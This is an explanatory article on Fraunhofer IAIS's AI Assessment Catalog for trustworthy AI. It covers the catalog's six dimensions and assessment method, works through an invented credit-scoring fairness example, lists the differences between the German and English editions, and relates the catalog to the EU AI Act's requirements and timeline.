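# The English edition of Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog (2023)

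## What is the AI Assessment Catalog, and why was it written?

The AI Assessment Catalog (in German, KI-Prüfkatalog) is a guideline of about 160 pages for judging whether a particular application of machine learning is trustworthy. It comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, part of Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes. The English edition, *Guideline for Designing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, is a translation of the German one. Fourteen people wrote the catalog, almost all of them at the institute. They include Maximilian Poretschkin, who leads the institute's team for AI assurance and certification, and Stefan Wrobel, who directs the institute and is a professor of computer science at the University of Bonn. The economics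 ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the German state where the institute is based, funded the work.

Developers can use the catalog while they build an AI application, to document why it is trustworthy. Assessors and auditors can use the catalog to check that documentation or to plan their own tests. In the catalog, an "AI application" is the function that a machine-learning model performs in a given setting, together with the software around it. In a self-driving car, for example, pedestrian detection is an AI application. It includes the modules that check the model's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route.

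### Principles without tests

By 2021 Europe had plenty of principles for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's advisory group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, had published ethics guidelines with seven key requirements in April 2019. Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, under which "high-risk" systems would have to pass a conformity assessment to show that they meet the law's requirements. The draft mostly left open what an assessor would measure. It allowed wide discretion and left the details to technical standards, but a German standardisation roadmap had found in late 2020 that few such standards were available.

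Ordinary software testing is not enough for AI systems. Poretschkin explains in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that testers normally break a program into small units, test each one and combine the results. A neural network usually can't be divided this way, so they have to test it as a whole, sometimes against a practically unlimited range of inputs. The results may also become outdated, because the model may keep learning or its surroundings may change. Schmitz, Akila and three other contributors to the catalog contrast AI testing with construction, where an engineer can prove by calculation that a building will stand, barring a huge earthquake. In *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (2022), they wrote that methods for proving comparable things about machine-learning models existed but were not yet advanced enough for practical use.

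Even when a system's quality can be measured, the score required depends on how the system is used. The catalog's introduction takes an example from the standardisation roadmap, the BLEU score (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one, with 100 meaning a perfect match. The recommended minimum is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, so a system that scores 40 is good enough for the posts but not for the letters.

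This is an easy case, because the example assumes a metric and varies only the threshold. Fairness is harder because the metric must also be chosen. Schmitz and colleagues count over 20 proposed fairness metrics, each of which captures a different aspect of discrimination, and they found no official statement on which one to use in which situation or what value to accept. They consider it unclear how to measure some other qualities at all, such as how much freedom an application leaves its users.

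Poretschkin and colleagues set no general thresholds because, they argue, any fixed minimum would be too low for some applications and too strict for others. The catalog contains accepted metrics and guidance on choosing among them. Its users have to pick the metrics and target ranges for their application and justify that choice. This is probably the only way to cover everything from credit scoring to the inspection of car bodies in one document. But it leaves the hardest judgement to the users, and two careful teams could set different standards for very similar products.

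### From white paper to catalog

In May 2019, well before the draft EU law, the institute and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national cybersecurity authority, announced that they would develop a catalog so that technical inspection bodies could judge AI applications competently. Fraunhofer IAIS's press release, *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), gives early 2020 as the planned publication date. The work ran under KI.NRW, a platform for moving AI research into business. The state government had launched it at the end of 2018, with Fraunhofer IAIS in charge.

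Certification was meant to serve industrial policy as well as ethics. Andreas Pinkwart, then the state's economics minister, said in the same release that it would secure the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" and promote competition between suppliers.

The white paper *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* followed in the summer of 2019. In it, Cremers, Englander and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers from Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne, set out what a certificate should cover. They built on the expert group's guidelines but found them too general, because the guidelines did not deal with the details of national law and the expert group had not written its ethical requirements with certification in mind. The white paper proposed six "audit areas", designed so that, as far as possible, an individual specialist could evaluate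 each one. The catalog uses the same six but calls them "dimensions".

Cremers and colleagues also wanted the catalog to be a "living document" that computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers would keep updating. Special catalogs for certain application areas and risk classes were to follow, and certification was to begin once the first version was out.

That schedule slipped, and the German edition appeared in July 2021. By then the work had become part of a larger effort. In November 2020, the institute and the BSI signed a cooperation agreement to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) names Zertifizierte KI (Certified AI) as the agreement's first big project. It started in March 2021 with money from the state. According to *Certified AI* from DIN, the German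 standards body, it has been extended to December 2026. Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates the project, and its partners are the universities of Bonn and Cologne, RWTH Aachen University and DIN. The BSI and about 25 other organisations, from fields such as telecommunications and finance, are associated partners. DIN is responsible for testing results with prospective users and bringing the useful ones into European and international standardisation.

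Fraunhofer IAIS wrote the catalog, runs the platform behind it and coordinates the project meant to turn such work into standards. It also sells help with assessments, and its web page for the catalog, *AI Assessment Catalog*, invites companies to book a consultation. These ties are a reason to look for opinions of the catalog from outside the institute and the ministry that funded it, though they don't count against the method.

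### The six dimensions

Each dimension stands for one broad way in which an application could fail the people who use it or whom it affects.

- Fairness: the application should not treat anyone worse without justification, for instance because its training data contain too few people like them.
- Autonomy and control: the application should act on its own only as far as its task warrants, and people should keep enough freedom and information to decide for themselves.
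- Transparency: users and experts should each be able to understand the application as well as they need to, and someone should be able to reproduce and justify its results.
- Reliability: the model should be right on normal inputs, cope with noisy or manipulated ones, and come with a realistic estimate of its own uncertainty.
- Safety and security: the software around the model should keep a malfunction from hurting people or damaging property, and should protect the application against attack.
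- Data protection: personal data and trade secrets should stay protected while developers build the application and while it runs.

Cremers and colleagues count a model's own ability to withstand manipulated inputs as reliability. Security begins where the model cannot handle such inputs and the surrounding software has to. The white paper mentions a traffic-sign recognition system that was completely confused by inconspicuous stickers on the signs. Someone from IT security would call that an attack and file it under security, so the division takes some getting used to. The catalog follows it too, placing manipulated inputs under the robustness of the model and most of the security measures in the software around it.

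The catalog has no separate dimension for societal and environmental well-being, one of the expert group's seven requirements. Training a large model can use a great deal of energy, and Schmitz and colleagues accept that sustainability matters. But they doubt that anyone can assess it by examining a product alone, since the environmental impact depends on how the electricity was generated. Their reasoning depends on a more basic decision about what the catalog is for.

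### Assessing a product or an organisation

To decide whether to trust an AI application, an assessor can examine the application itself or the organisation that builds and runs it. Poretschkin calls the first product testing and the second process testing. Process testing assumes that good processes lead to good applications. In product testing, the assessor checks what a specific application does, or uses a structured risk analysis to show that its developers have dealt with the significant risks.

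The expert group's guidelines mix the two. As Schmitz and colleagues point out, only an organisation can follow the recommendation to set up a way for people to report bias, while the recommendation to monitor fairness with metrics requires a technical examination of a particular system. The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for each recommendation.

The catalog is mainly a tool for testing products, because a company can have exemplary procedures and still release a credit-scoring model that rejects women it would accept if they were men. Schmitz and colleagues consider certification of a company's AI management system (its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI) a sensible basis for trust, but they say it cannot replace technical verification of the AI system itself.

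The catalog still covers some organisational matters. Machine-learning applications can change after the test, so it includes requirements for how the operator will monitor the application once it is running. Some findings also raise questions that testing can't settle. If an assessor finds that a credit-scoring model can be more accurate or fairer, but not both, somebody in the bank has to decide which matters more and answer for the remaining risk. The catalog's last chapter therefore recommends that organisations create an authority with that responsibility. The institute addressed the organisational side itself in a separate study commissioned by Microsoft. Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Management Systems promote Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes the study as a comparison of current guidelines with a draft international standard for AI management systems.

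In 2022 Schmitz and colleagues thought the organisational side was more advanced than the product side, with good practice emerging and standards on the way. Many tools existed for testing products, but there was a gap between what they measured and any formal requirement for calling a risk sufficiently controlled. This was a frank assessment, because the catalog covers products and five of its authors wrote this a year after its German publication.

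### Borrowings from IT security, and two neighbours

Security specialists had long faced the problem that the BLEU example illustrates. "Resistant to manipulation" means one thing for a power station and another for a shop's website, so they start from the risks of the particular system. Poretschkin and colleagues cite two security schemes as models. One is IT-Grundschutz ("IT baseline protection"), the BSI's method for securing an organisation's information technology. The catalog takes from it the protection requirement, which rates the damage that a failure in one dimension could cause as low, medium or high, and so determines whether that dimension needs a closer look. The other is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. Like both schemes, the catalog first analyses the risks of the specific case, then derives objectives from them, and then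 criteria for testing.

An AI application is often one part of a product that already has to undergo other tests, and the draft EU law would have made some AI checks part of existing procedures for product safety and bank supervision. The catalog therefore leaves code quality and hardware security to the standards that already cover them.

The catalog lacks a useful part of the Common Criteria: protection profiles, which set security requirements for a whole class of products so that nobody has to argue them afresh each time. As a next step, Schmitz and colleagues propose defining classes of AI use, by sector or environment, and setting criteria for each. Such a system would make the 45 for medical letters a rule rather than an example, and it would be close to the special catalogs promised in the 2019 white paper.

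The catalog's introduction briefly compares it with two existing German documents that were also meant to turn principles into checks. One is BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), published that February as an extension of C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud computing. AIC4 describes its criteria as a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. Poretschkin and colleagues grant that it addresses the right subjects, among them robustness, explainability and bias, but object that it neither specifies the requirements nor helps an assessor tell whether a given system meets them. The criticism is a little awkward, given that BSI was a partner in drafting the Fraunhofer catalog, which also leaves a good deal unspecified because it sets no thresholds.

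The AI Ethics Impact Group's framework, which the Bertelsmann foundation published in 2020, is aimed more at end users. It breaks values such as justice and privacy down into things one can measure, and expresses the result in grades modelled on the energy labels of household appliances. Poretschkin and colleagues credit it with making important qualities visible to these users, but find that it lacks a closer analysis of the application from a computer scientist's point of view. Their own catalog is stronger on technical analysis but less accessible. It leads to a "safeguarding argumentation", a documented case that the measures taken meet the criteria set for the application, and it takes an expert to judge whether that case holds.

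## How does an assessment under the catalog work?

An assessment has two phases. In the first, the team rates how much each dimension matters for the application, analyses the risks in the dimensions that matter, and turns those risks into criteria it can check. In the second, it works up from the measures taken to a verdict on the whole application. The team may be the developers themselves or outside assessors. An assessor who only reviews the developers' documentation judges whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate, but Poretschkin and colleagues think separate tests give more assurance.

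A bank that automates its decisions on consumer loans can serve as an example. The bank and its figures are invented, but it follows the catalog's steps.

### Drawing the boundary

An outside assessment begins with the AI profile, a short questionnaire. The bank describes what its application does, its inputs and outputs, where it should not be used, how much people supervise it, and whether the model keeps learning in operation. The answers can be brief because they only give the assessor an overview.

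The assessor also has to know what counts as part of the AI application, which consists of an "AI component" and its "embedding". The AI component is the machine-learning model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. In the bank's case, the model turns data about an applicant into a credit score, and the component also includes the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no. The embedding is the ordinary software around the component, such as the code that checks a form for missing entries or shows the result to a loan officer.

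The verdict applies to the whole application, not just the model. A mediocre model may be good enough if the embedding catches its errors. Later software can also make the results unfair by mishandling a fair model's scores. The catalog assumes one AI component per application. A bank that combined its credit model with a separate fraud detector could examine each, but the catalog gives no guidance on how the two interact.

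### The 19 risk areas

Each dimension divides into risk areas, which group related risks that similar measures can reduce.

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness (FN) | Fairness (FN); control of dynamics (CD) |
| Autonomy and control (AC) | Task distribution between humans and the AI application (TD); information and empowerment of users and affected persons (IE) |
| Transparency (TR) | Transparency for users and affected persons (UA); transparency for experts (EX); auditability (AU); control of dynamics (CD) |
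| Reliability (RE) | Reliability in standard cases (SC); robustness (RO); intercepting errors at model level (IM); uncertainty estimation (UE); control of dynamics (CD) |
| Safety and security (S) | Functional safety (FS); integrity and availability (IA); control of dynamics (CD) |
| Data protection (DP) | Personal data (PD); business-relevant information (BI); control of dynamics (CD) |

The reliability areas depend on the "application domain", meaning the inputs that the application should process correctly. In a system that handles loan requests from private customers, an ordinary request is a standard case. A request with a typing error in the salary concerns robustness, because the model should still handle it. The model should not answer a request from a company, and the component should intercept it. Uncertainty estimation concerns the model's stated confidence. For example, about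 90% of the decisions it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

"Control of dynamics" appears in every dimension except autonomy and control. It covers what can go wrong after the assessment, particularly two kinds of drift. In concept drift, conditions outside the application change. For example, a face recognition system trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has to deal with masks, or a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums. In model drift, the model changes because it keeps learning, for example from user labels that reflect a passing prejudice.

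An application can pass the assessment before it goes into operation. In that case, the assessor judges whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient, because no monitoring has taken place yet. Poretschkin and colleagues say that an assessment during operation should also check whether the monitoring takes place and works.

### Downward: from damage to criteria

The team first rates the protection requirement of each dimension as low, medium or high. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, with one exception. If the team relies on the embedding to respond to errors that the model detects, it has to examine functional safety even when the safety and security dimension as a whole is rated low.

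Each dimension has its own table of definitions and examples, and the same application can be rated differently across dimensions. A route planner is rated low for autonomy and control because it has little influence on what people do, but medium for reliability because a poor one wastes time and fuel. Automated lending is rated high for fairness and reliability, and also for data protection because it uses account information. Some of the examples are debatable. The fairness table rates recommendations for personalised advertising "low", a category for applications that process no data revealing characteristics such as age or gender, although advertisers often select their audience by these characteristics.

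The reliability dimension can never be rated low. A low rating would mean that wrong outputs could do no more than negligible damage, even financially. In that case, Poretschkin and colleagues argue, a program that generated random outputs would do just as well, and there would be no point in assessing the application. They add that assessing the other dimensions is meaningful only if the application has a minimum of working functionality.

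For dimensions rated medium or high, the team analyses each risk area to determine which risks are relevant in this setting and how much damage they could do. A handwriting recognition error is tolerable when the software suggests word completions, but much less so when it verifies signatures on contracts. The catalog lists typical risks, but the team still has to look for others. The team then sets objectives, which state the conditions under which the remaining risk would be acceptable.

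Finally, the team turns the objectives into criteria, with a metric and a target interval where possible, though some criteria can only be qualitative. For the division of tasks between people and machine, the team chooses among four levels of autonomy, from an application that only assists to one that acts without human involvement. Poretschkin and colleagues classify automated lending as "human-on-the-loop" because the application normally decides alone, but a person supervises it and can overturn its decisions afterwards.

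### Upward: from measures to a verdict

The team now has to show that the application meets its criteria. The catalog sorts possible measures by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the embedding or the operation of the application. Because it does this separately for each risk area, a developer looking for every measure on data has to consult all six dimensions, as *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes. The team doesn't have to take every measure and can add others that the catalog doesn't list, but the measures it takes must together reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

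Each measure carries a label for the evidence it requires:

- "Do" is documentation, detailed enough for a competent outsider to understand why the measure works.
- "Te" is a test report, including the test data and set-up as well as the results.
- "Pr" is a description of a process that people will follow during operation.

Many measures call for more than one kind of evidence. In an example from the reliability chapter, developers searched systematically for weaknesses in a model that separated ships from other objects. They found that it was mainly recognising the pattern of waves on the water, and retrained it on images with more varied waves. The catalog calls for both documentation and a test report for a search like this. However, it requires documentation much more often than test reports. Only four of the twelve measures in the fairness chapter call for a test report.

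The team uses identifiers to refer to documents in the file instead of repeating them. In [FN-R-CD-CR-01], FN is the fairness dimension, R indicates a risk area, CD is control of dynamics, CR means criterion and 01 is its number. Other identifiers have RI (risk analysis and objectives), ME (measure) or OA (overall assessment of a risk area) in place of CR. [FN-P] is the protection requirement for fairness, and [FN-S] is the summary of that dimension. Each identifier should be unique, but the English edition uses [DP-R-BI-ME-08] for both federated learning and the storage and deletion of data.

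In the overall assessment of a risk area, the team compares the results with the criteria and records every shortfall, including partial ones. A shortfall doesn't automatically mean failure. In the summary of the dimension, the team collects the shortfalls and rates the combined residual risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. It also notes any measure that might do harm in another dimension. For example, publishing more about how a model works can help attackers.

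The final rule, [AT], combines the dimensions that have a medium or high protection requirement:

- If the residual risks in any of these dimensions are unacceptable, the application must not be deemed trustworthy.
- If they are negligible in every one of these dimensions, the application is to be deemed trustworthy.
- If none are unacceptable but some are more than negligible, the application can pass only if the team plausibly shows that all the remaining risks stem from barely avoidable conflicts between dimensions, and explains its priorities. Otherwise it should not be classified as trustworthy.

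In the last case, even a successful argument doesn't guarantee a positive verdict, and the team has to explain in detail any positive verdict it gives. There is no overall score, so excellent results in five dimensions can't make up for an unacceptable risk in the sixth.

Read literally, the rule is stricter than the word "acceptable" suggests. Suppose the bank's model is somewhat unreliable for self-employed applicants because its developers ran out of time to collect more examples, and the team rates this risk as non-negligible but acceptable. No other dimension benefits from the weakness, so the team can't justify it as a trade-off and the application should fail. Yet Poretschkin and colleagues elsewhere describe the ideal as every risk being at an acceptable level, which this model would satisfy. The two passages aren't quite consistent. In practice a team could avoid the problem by calling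 the risk negligible, but the result would then depend heavily on a word that the catalog doesn't define in numbers.

### The bank's loans in numbers

The bank tests its model on 2,000 past applications that it kept out of the training data, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women. It counts the model's output as correct when it matches a loan officer's decision on the same application, and it aims for an accuracy of at least 86%.

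Since automated lending is one of the catalog's own examples of a high protection requirement for fairness, the rating under [FN-P] is easy to justify. In [FN-R-FN-RI-01] the bank identifies groups that the model might put at a disadvantage, among them women. In [FN-R-FN-RI-02] it has to say what fairness means here, and it decides that men and women should get loans at similar rates. For [FN-R-FN-CR-01] it chooses a matching metric, the statistical parity difference:

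|P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)|

This is the gap between the approval rates of men (group A) and women (group B). The bank sets itself a maximum gap of 0.05.

The model approves 300 men and 240 women. The difference in approval rates is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the model misses the target. Under [FN-R-FN-ME-04], which covers post-processing, the bank raises the cut-off slightly for men and lowers it for women. The model now approves 290 men and 250 women, which reduces the difference to 0.04.

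This changes 20 of the 2,000 decisions, so accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. In this example, the model had agreed with the loan officers on all 20, which is the worst case, and the officers had approved 300 of the men and 240 of the women. Those are the same totals as the model's at first, though not always the same people.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved, of 1,000 | 300 | 290 |
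| Women approved, of 1,000 | 240 | 250 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Men approved by both officer and model | 222 of 300 (74%) | 212 of 300 (71%) |
| Women approved by both officer and model | 178 of 240 (74%) | 178 of 240 (74%) |

The bank records in [FN-R-FN-OA] that it has met its target for the model's decisions. For control of dynamics, it commits to recalculating the difference every three months. In [FN-S] it rates the remaining fairness risk as negligible, but notes that the remedy has somewhat reduced the model's accuracy. As a result, the model now misses its target in the reliability dimension by a point. The bank documents this shortfall in [RE-R-SC-OA], and in [RE-S] it rates the risk as non-negligible but acceptable.

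If the other dimensions show only negligible risks, the result depends on whether the lost point was barely avoidable. Fairness and reliability both have a high protection requirement, so the ratings don't determine which should come first. The bank can argue that its loan officers may have treated women unfairly, in which case a model that agrees with them less often isn't necessarily worse. Poretschkin and colleagues describe this conflict in their chapter on trade-offs, also using creditworthiness as the example. They explain that a model can't achieve statistical parity and also reproduce unfair data perfectly.

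An assessor might reply that the bank has tried only one remedy. [FN-R-FN-ME-02] lists several that work on the training data, including reweighing, which gives some examples more influence than others. If a model retrained this way reached 0.04 and kept its 86%, the loss was avoidable, and the version with the adjusted cut-offs should not pass.

The separate cut-offs also mean that a man and a woman with the same score can now get different answers. The cut-offs improve group fairness, which compares results across groups, but reduce individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. [FN-R-FN-RI-02] also requires the bank to show that its approach is compatible with equal treatment law, which could well be harder than getting from 0.06 to 0.04.

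### Who sets the thresholds?

The bank set both the limit of 0.05 and the accuracy target of 86%. With a limit of 0.07, the original model would have passed unchanged, and with a target of 85%, there would have been no shortfall to explain after the adjustment. The catalog contains no figure that would rule out either alternative.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. The bank could have chosen equal opportunity, which is also on the catalog's list and here compares the model's approval rates for men and women whom the loan officers had approved. By that measure, the original model was already fair, at 74% for both groups, and the remedy created a gap of about 3.5 percentage points. The statistical parity difference also has a weakness, because a bank that approved 80 of 1,000 men and 30 of 1,000 women would meet the 0.05 target even though men would be more than twice as likely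 to get a loan.

The catalog leaves these decisions open because no single threshold would suit every application, and even among lenders a sensible limit may depend on the product and the applicants. It does restrict the choice, though. The fairness chapter lists 19 definitions, and a team that uses none of them has to say why. A team also has to explain how it deals with definitions that conflict, so the bank should not simply leave equal opportunity out of its file. The order of the steps also limits the team's freedom, provided that the team sets its targets before it sees the test results. But a reviewer who finds 0.05 too lenient can only challenge the reasoning behind it, and may well fail a model that the bank's team has passed.

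Other methods have this problem too. A survey of the field, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), found that frameworks for assessing AI risk rely mainly on assessors' subjective evaluation, collected through questions or checklists. To expose disagreement, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a method in which assessors first make their estimates independently and must compare the assumptions behind them if the estimates differ widely. The catalog's procedure has no such step, so the bank's 0.05 would get a second opinion only if somebody asked for one.

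## What changed from the German edition, and what has dated since?

Very little changed. The English edition is a translation of the 2021 text rather than a revision, and the institute calls it the "First edition of the English translation" in the imprint. Both editions have the same ten chapters, the same 19 risk areas and, apart from one verb, the same final decision rule. But readers can easily mistake the English text for an updated edition, because the titles and dates in circulation don't match.

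### One text, two titles and several dates

Fraunhofer IAIS published the German edition, *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, in July 2021. The English edition has January 2023 in its imprint, but Fraunhofer's publication repository lists it under February 2023, with the DOI 10.24406/publica-2991. The repository gives the title as *Guideline for Designing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a literal translation of the German. The English edition went to arXiv on 20 June 2023 as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the title also used on the institute's web page. Its arXiv number, which includes the month, is from July.

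A bibliography can therefore correctly give either 2021 or 2023, and either title. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, an English-language paper from July 2023, cites the catalog as a work of 2021. "Poretschkin et al." is also ambiguous, because the catalog's footnotes list the 2019 white paper under Poretschkin's name. The German title page and the repository entry for the English edition list the same fourteen authors in the same order, and differ only in spelling one name "Voss" or "Voß".

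In these citations, the year 2023 only means that the writer used the English text, so 2021 is the better guide to how current the contents are.

### What the translation altered

The changes are mostly minor in the parts compared line by line, which are the foreword, the summary, chapter 1, the opening of chapter 2, the last pages of chapter 9 and all of chapter 10. These parts make up about 17 of the German edition's 163 pages. For the chapters in between, the comparison covers only the risk areas and their codes, so individual measures there may have changed.

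The English edition lists Andreas Pinkwart, who wrote the foreword as economics minister, as the "former" minister. Two works that the German footnotes list as forthcoming are now available. One is the institute's study of AI management systems, which appears under its published title in chapter 1 but still under its working title in chapter 10. The introduction no longer describes the draft EU law as "recently published". One web link has an access date in June 2023, five months after the date in the imprint. Someone may have edited the file before it went to arXiv, or the date may be a misprint for June 2021, the access date for many of the other links.

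The English edition also has 88 footnotes, one more than the German. The numbering matches up to footnote 19, in chapter 2, but the English numbers are one higher by chapter 10, so the extra footnote is somewhere between those points.

German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for protection against accidents and protection against attackers. The translators call the dimension "safety and security", though in places they write only "security". They also recoded the identifiers, so that [DS-R-BD-MA-01], a measure on consent, complaints and the deletion of personal data, became [DP-R-CD-ME-01]. Anyone comparing a file prepared with the German edition against the English text needs a key:

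| Dimension | German codes (dimension: risk areas) | English codes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | FN: FN, BD | FN: FN, CD |
| Autonomy and control | AK: GE, IB | AC: TD, IE |
| Transparency | TR: NB, EX, AF, BD | TR: UA, EX, AU, CD |
| Reliability | VE: RE, RO, AF, UN, BD | RE: SC, RO, IM, UE, CD |
| Safety and security | SI: FS, IV, BD | S: FS, IA, CD |
| Data protection | DS: PD, GI, BD | DP: PD, BI, CD |

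The code RE is easy to misread across editions because in German it means a single risk area, reliability in standard cases (*Regelfall*), while in English it means the whole reliability dimension. However, the English codes remove one ambiguity in the German edition, where AF stands for both auditability and the interception of errors.

A few changes affect the meaning, and one of them corrects an error. In chapter 10 of the German edition, Poretschkin and colleagues wrote that *Gruppenfairness* (group fairness) conflicts with perfect prediction when the data are unfair. Group fairness is a family of metrics, and the statement isn't true of all of them. In the bank example, a model that predicted perfectly, copying every one of the loan officers' decisions, would have a statistical parity difference of 0.06. But it would approve 100% of the men and 100% of the women whom the officers had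 approved, so it would satisfy equal opportunity, another group fairness metric. The English edition has "statistical parity" instead of "group fairness", and the statement is true of that metric.

Another change makes the decision rule less clear. In the German edition, an application is "nicht als vertrauenswürdig einzustufen" (not to be classified as trustworthy) both when it has unacceptable risks and when it has lesser risks that the team can't justify as trade-offs. In the English edition, it "must not" be deemed trustworthy in the first case and "should not" be classified as such in the second. Technical standards normally use "should" for a recommendation, so an assessor working from the English text might think the second case allows some leeway, which the German text rules out.

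Other shifts are slighter:

- The German summary asks for targets that are objective and, if possible, measurable. The English asks for "objectives that are preferably measurable", perhaps because the translators wanted to avoid "objective objectives".
- According to the German introduction, technical standards for AI to a large extent did not exist yet. In the English they are "not yet widely available", which is milder.
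- In the German foreword, the institute's researchers had successfully "tested" the catalog in pilot assessments with companies. In the English they had successfully "applied" it, which need not involve checking whether the catalog itself works. Neither foreword gives any results.

### The EU AI Act, then and now

The translators did not update the legal references from 2021, so the English edition describes the AI Act as the Commission's draft of April 2021. This was still defensible in January 2023, before the law had passed. One of the catalog's more practical claims no longer matches the final version, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

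The claim concerns Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The European Commission's *Article 11* shows that the current law still requires the provider to prepare this documentation before the system goes on the market. Poretschkin and colleagues state in a footnote, which is the same in both languages, that the catalog covers points 1, 2, 3, 5 and part of point 8. But the final law has an additional point 4, so all the later points are now numbered one higher.

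| Content of the documentation | Point in the 2021 draft | Point in the final law | Does the catalog claim to cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the system | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Its elements and development process | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Monitoring, functioning and control | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | none | 4 | Not in the draft |
| Risk management system | 4 | 5 | No |
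| Changes over the life cycle | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Harmonised standards applied | 6 | 7 | No |
| EU declaration of conformity | 7 | 8 | No |
| Performance evaluation after market launch | 8 | 9 | Partly |

A provider who applied the footnote's point numbers to the final law would think that the catalog covers the description of the risk management system, a claim the catalog does not make. Point 8 would make no sense, because in the copy of the final annex published by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden, that point is a copy of the declaration of conformity. In today's numbering, the footnote should list points 1, 2, 3, 6 and part of 9.

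The new point 4 suits the catalog well, because teams that follow the catalog already have to justify their choice of metrics. Point 1 has become harder to cover, because the European Commission's *Annex IV* now requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with hardware and software outside it, "including with other AI systems". The catalog contains little on this.

As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals give the delayed preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The new dates are in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026:

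- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, so this is the date for the bank in the example.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as listed in Annex I.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

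CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, at the end of July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. One week later, European Parliament Research reported that all the others were still in development. At the end of November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

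EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, so it concerns the organisation rather than the product. The order of publication supports Schmitz and colleagues' view in 2022 that the organisational side was further along. The catalog's references to the law are out of date, but its point about missing standards still holds. In December 2026, a bank that wanted to test a credit model for fairness still had no harmonised standard to follow, and the catalog's list of metrics remained a reasonable place to start.

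### One AI component per application

The catalog's assumption that an application has only one AI component is also dated. Poretschkin and colleagues extend it to ensembles, in which several models jointly produce one answer, but not to separate models that do different jobs and pass results to each other.

Checking each model separately can miss a problem in the combination. Suppose the bank puts a fraud detector in front of its credit model and assesses the two as separate applications, each with a maximum statistical parity difference of 0.05. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the detector clears all the men and 960 of the women, a difference of 0.04. The credit model then approves 300 of the 1,000 men (30%) and 240 of the 960 women (25%), a difference of 0.05. Both models meet the limit, but 30% of all the men who applied get a loan and only 24% of the women, so the difference for the whole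 process is 0.06.

The bank could find this by measuring the final result, but no step in the catalog requires that. Errors can build up in a similar way when one model's wrong output becomes another's input.

### Foundation models

Another passage, in the definition of a model, has dated more obviously. Poretschkin and colleagues write that the input to a generative model is usually random numbers and may matter less than the task itself. That fits the image generators of the time, which turned random noise into pictures, but not a chatbot, whose answer depends on what the user types. The sentence remains in the English edition, which appeared shortly after the release of ChatGPT.

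Chatbots are built on foundation models, large models that one company trains for general use and others adapt to their own tasks. The institute covered them in a separate white paper, *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), which applies the catalog's risk-based method to them. The white paper explains how these models work, how developers build on them, and how a model's trustworthiness relates to that of the applications built on it. It also covers the requirements to expect from the AI Act and gives a procedure for meeting the requirements for trustworthiness. The method still assesses the application, which makes sense because the same language model might suggest recipes in one product and screen loan applicants in another.

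The hard part is probably getting access to the training data. The catalog recognises that outside suppliers can influence quality, and mentions cloud companies that provide basic services such as text recognition. But many of its measures concern the training data, which a bank that builds on another company's language model will usually not have seen. The bank would have to rely on the supplier's documentation, its own tests and the software around the model.

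After the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The white paper came out in May 2024, before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, and its chapter on legal requirements is based on a draft. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

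Fraunhofer IAIS lists no newer edition on its web page for the catalog. In December 2025, almost a year and a half after the AI Act was published, the page still described the Act as a law that "will soon be enacted". Cremers and colleagues had wanted the catalog to be a "living document", but the institute put its work on foundation models into a separate paper instead of updating the catalog.

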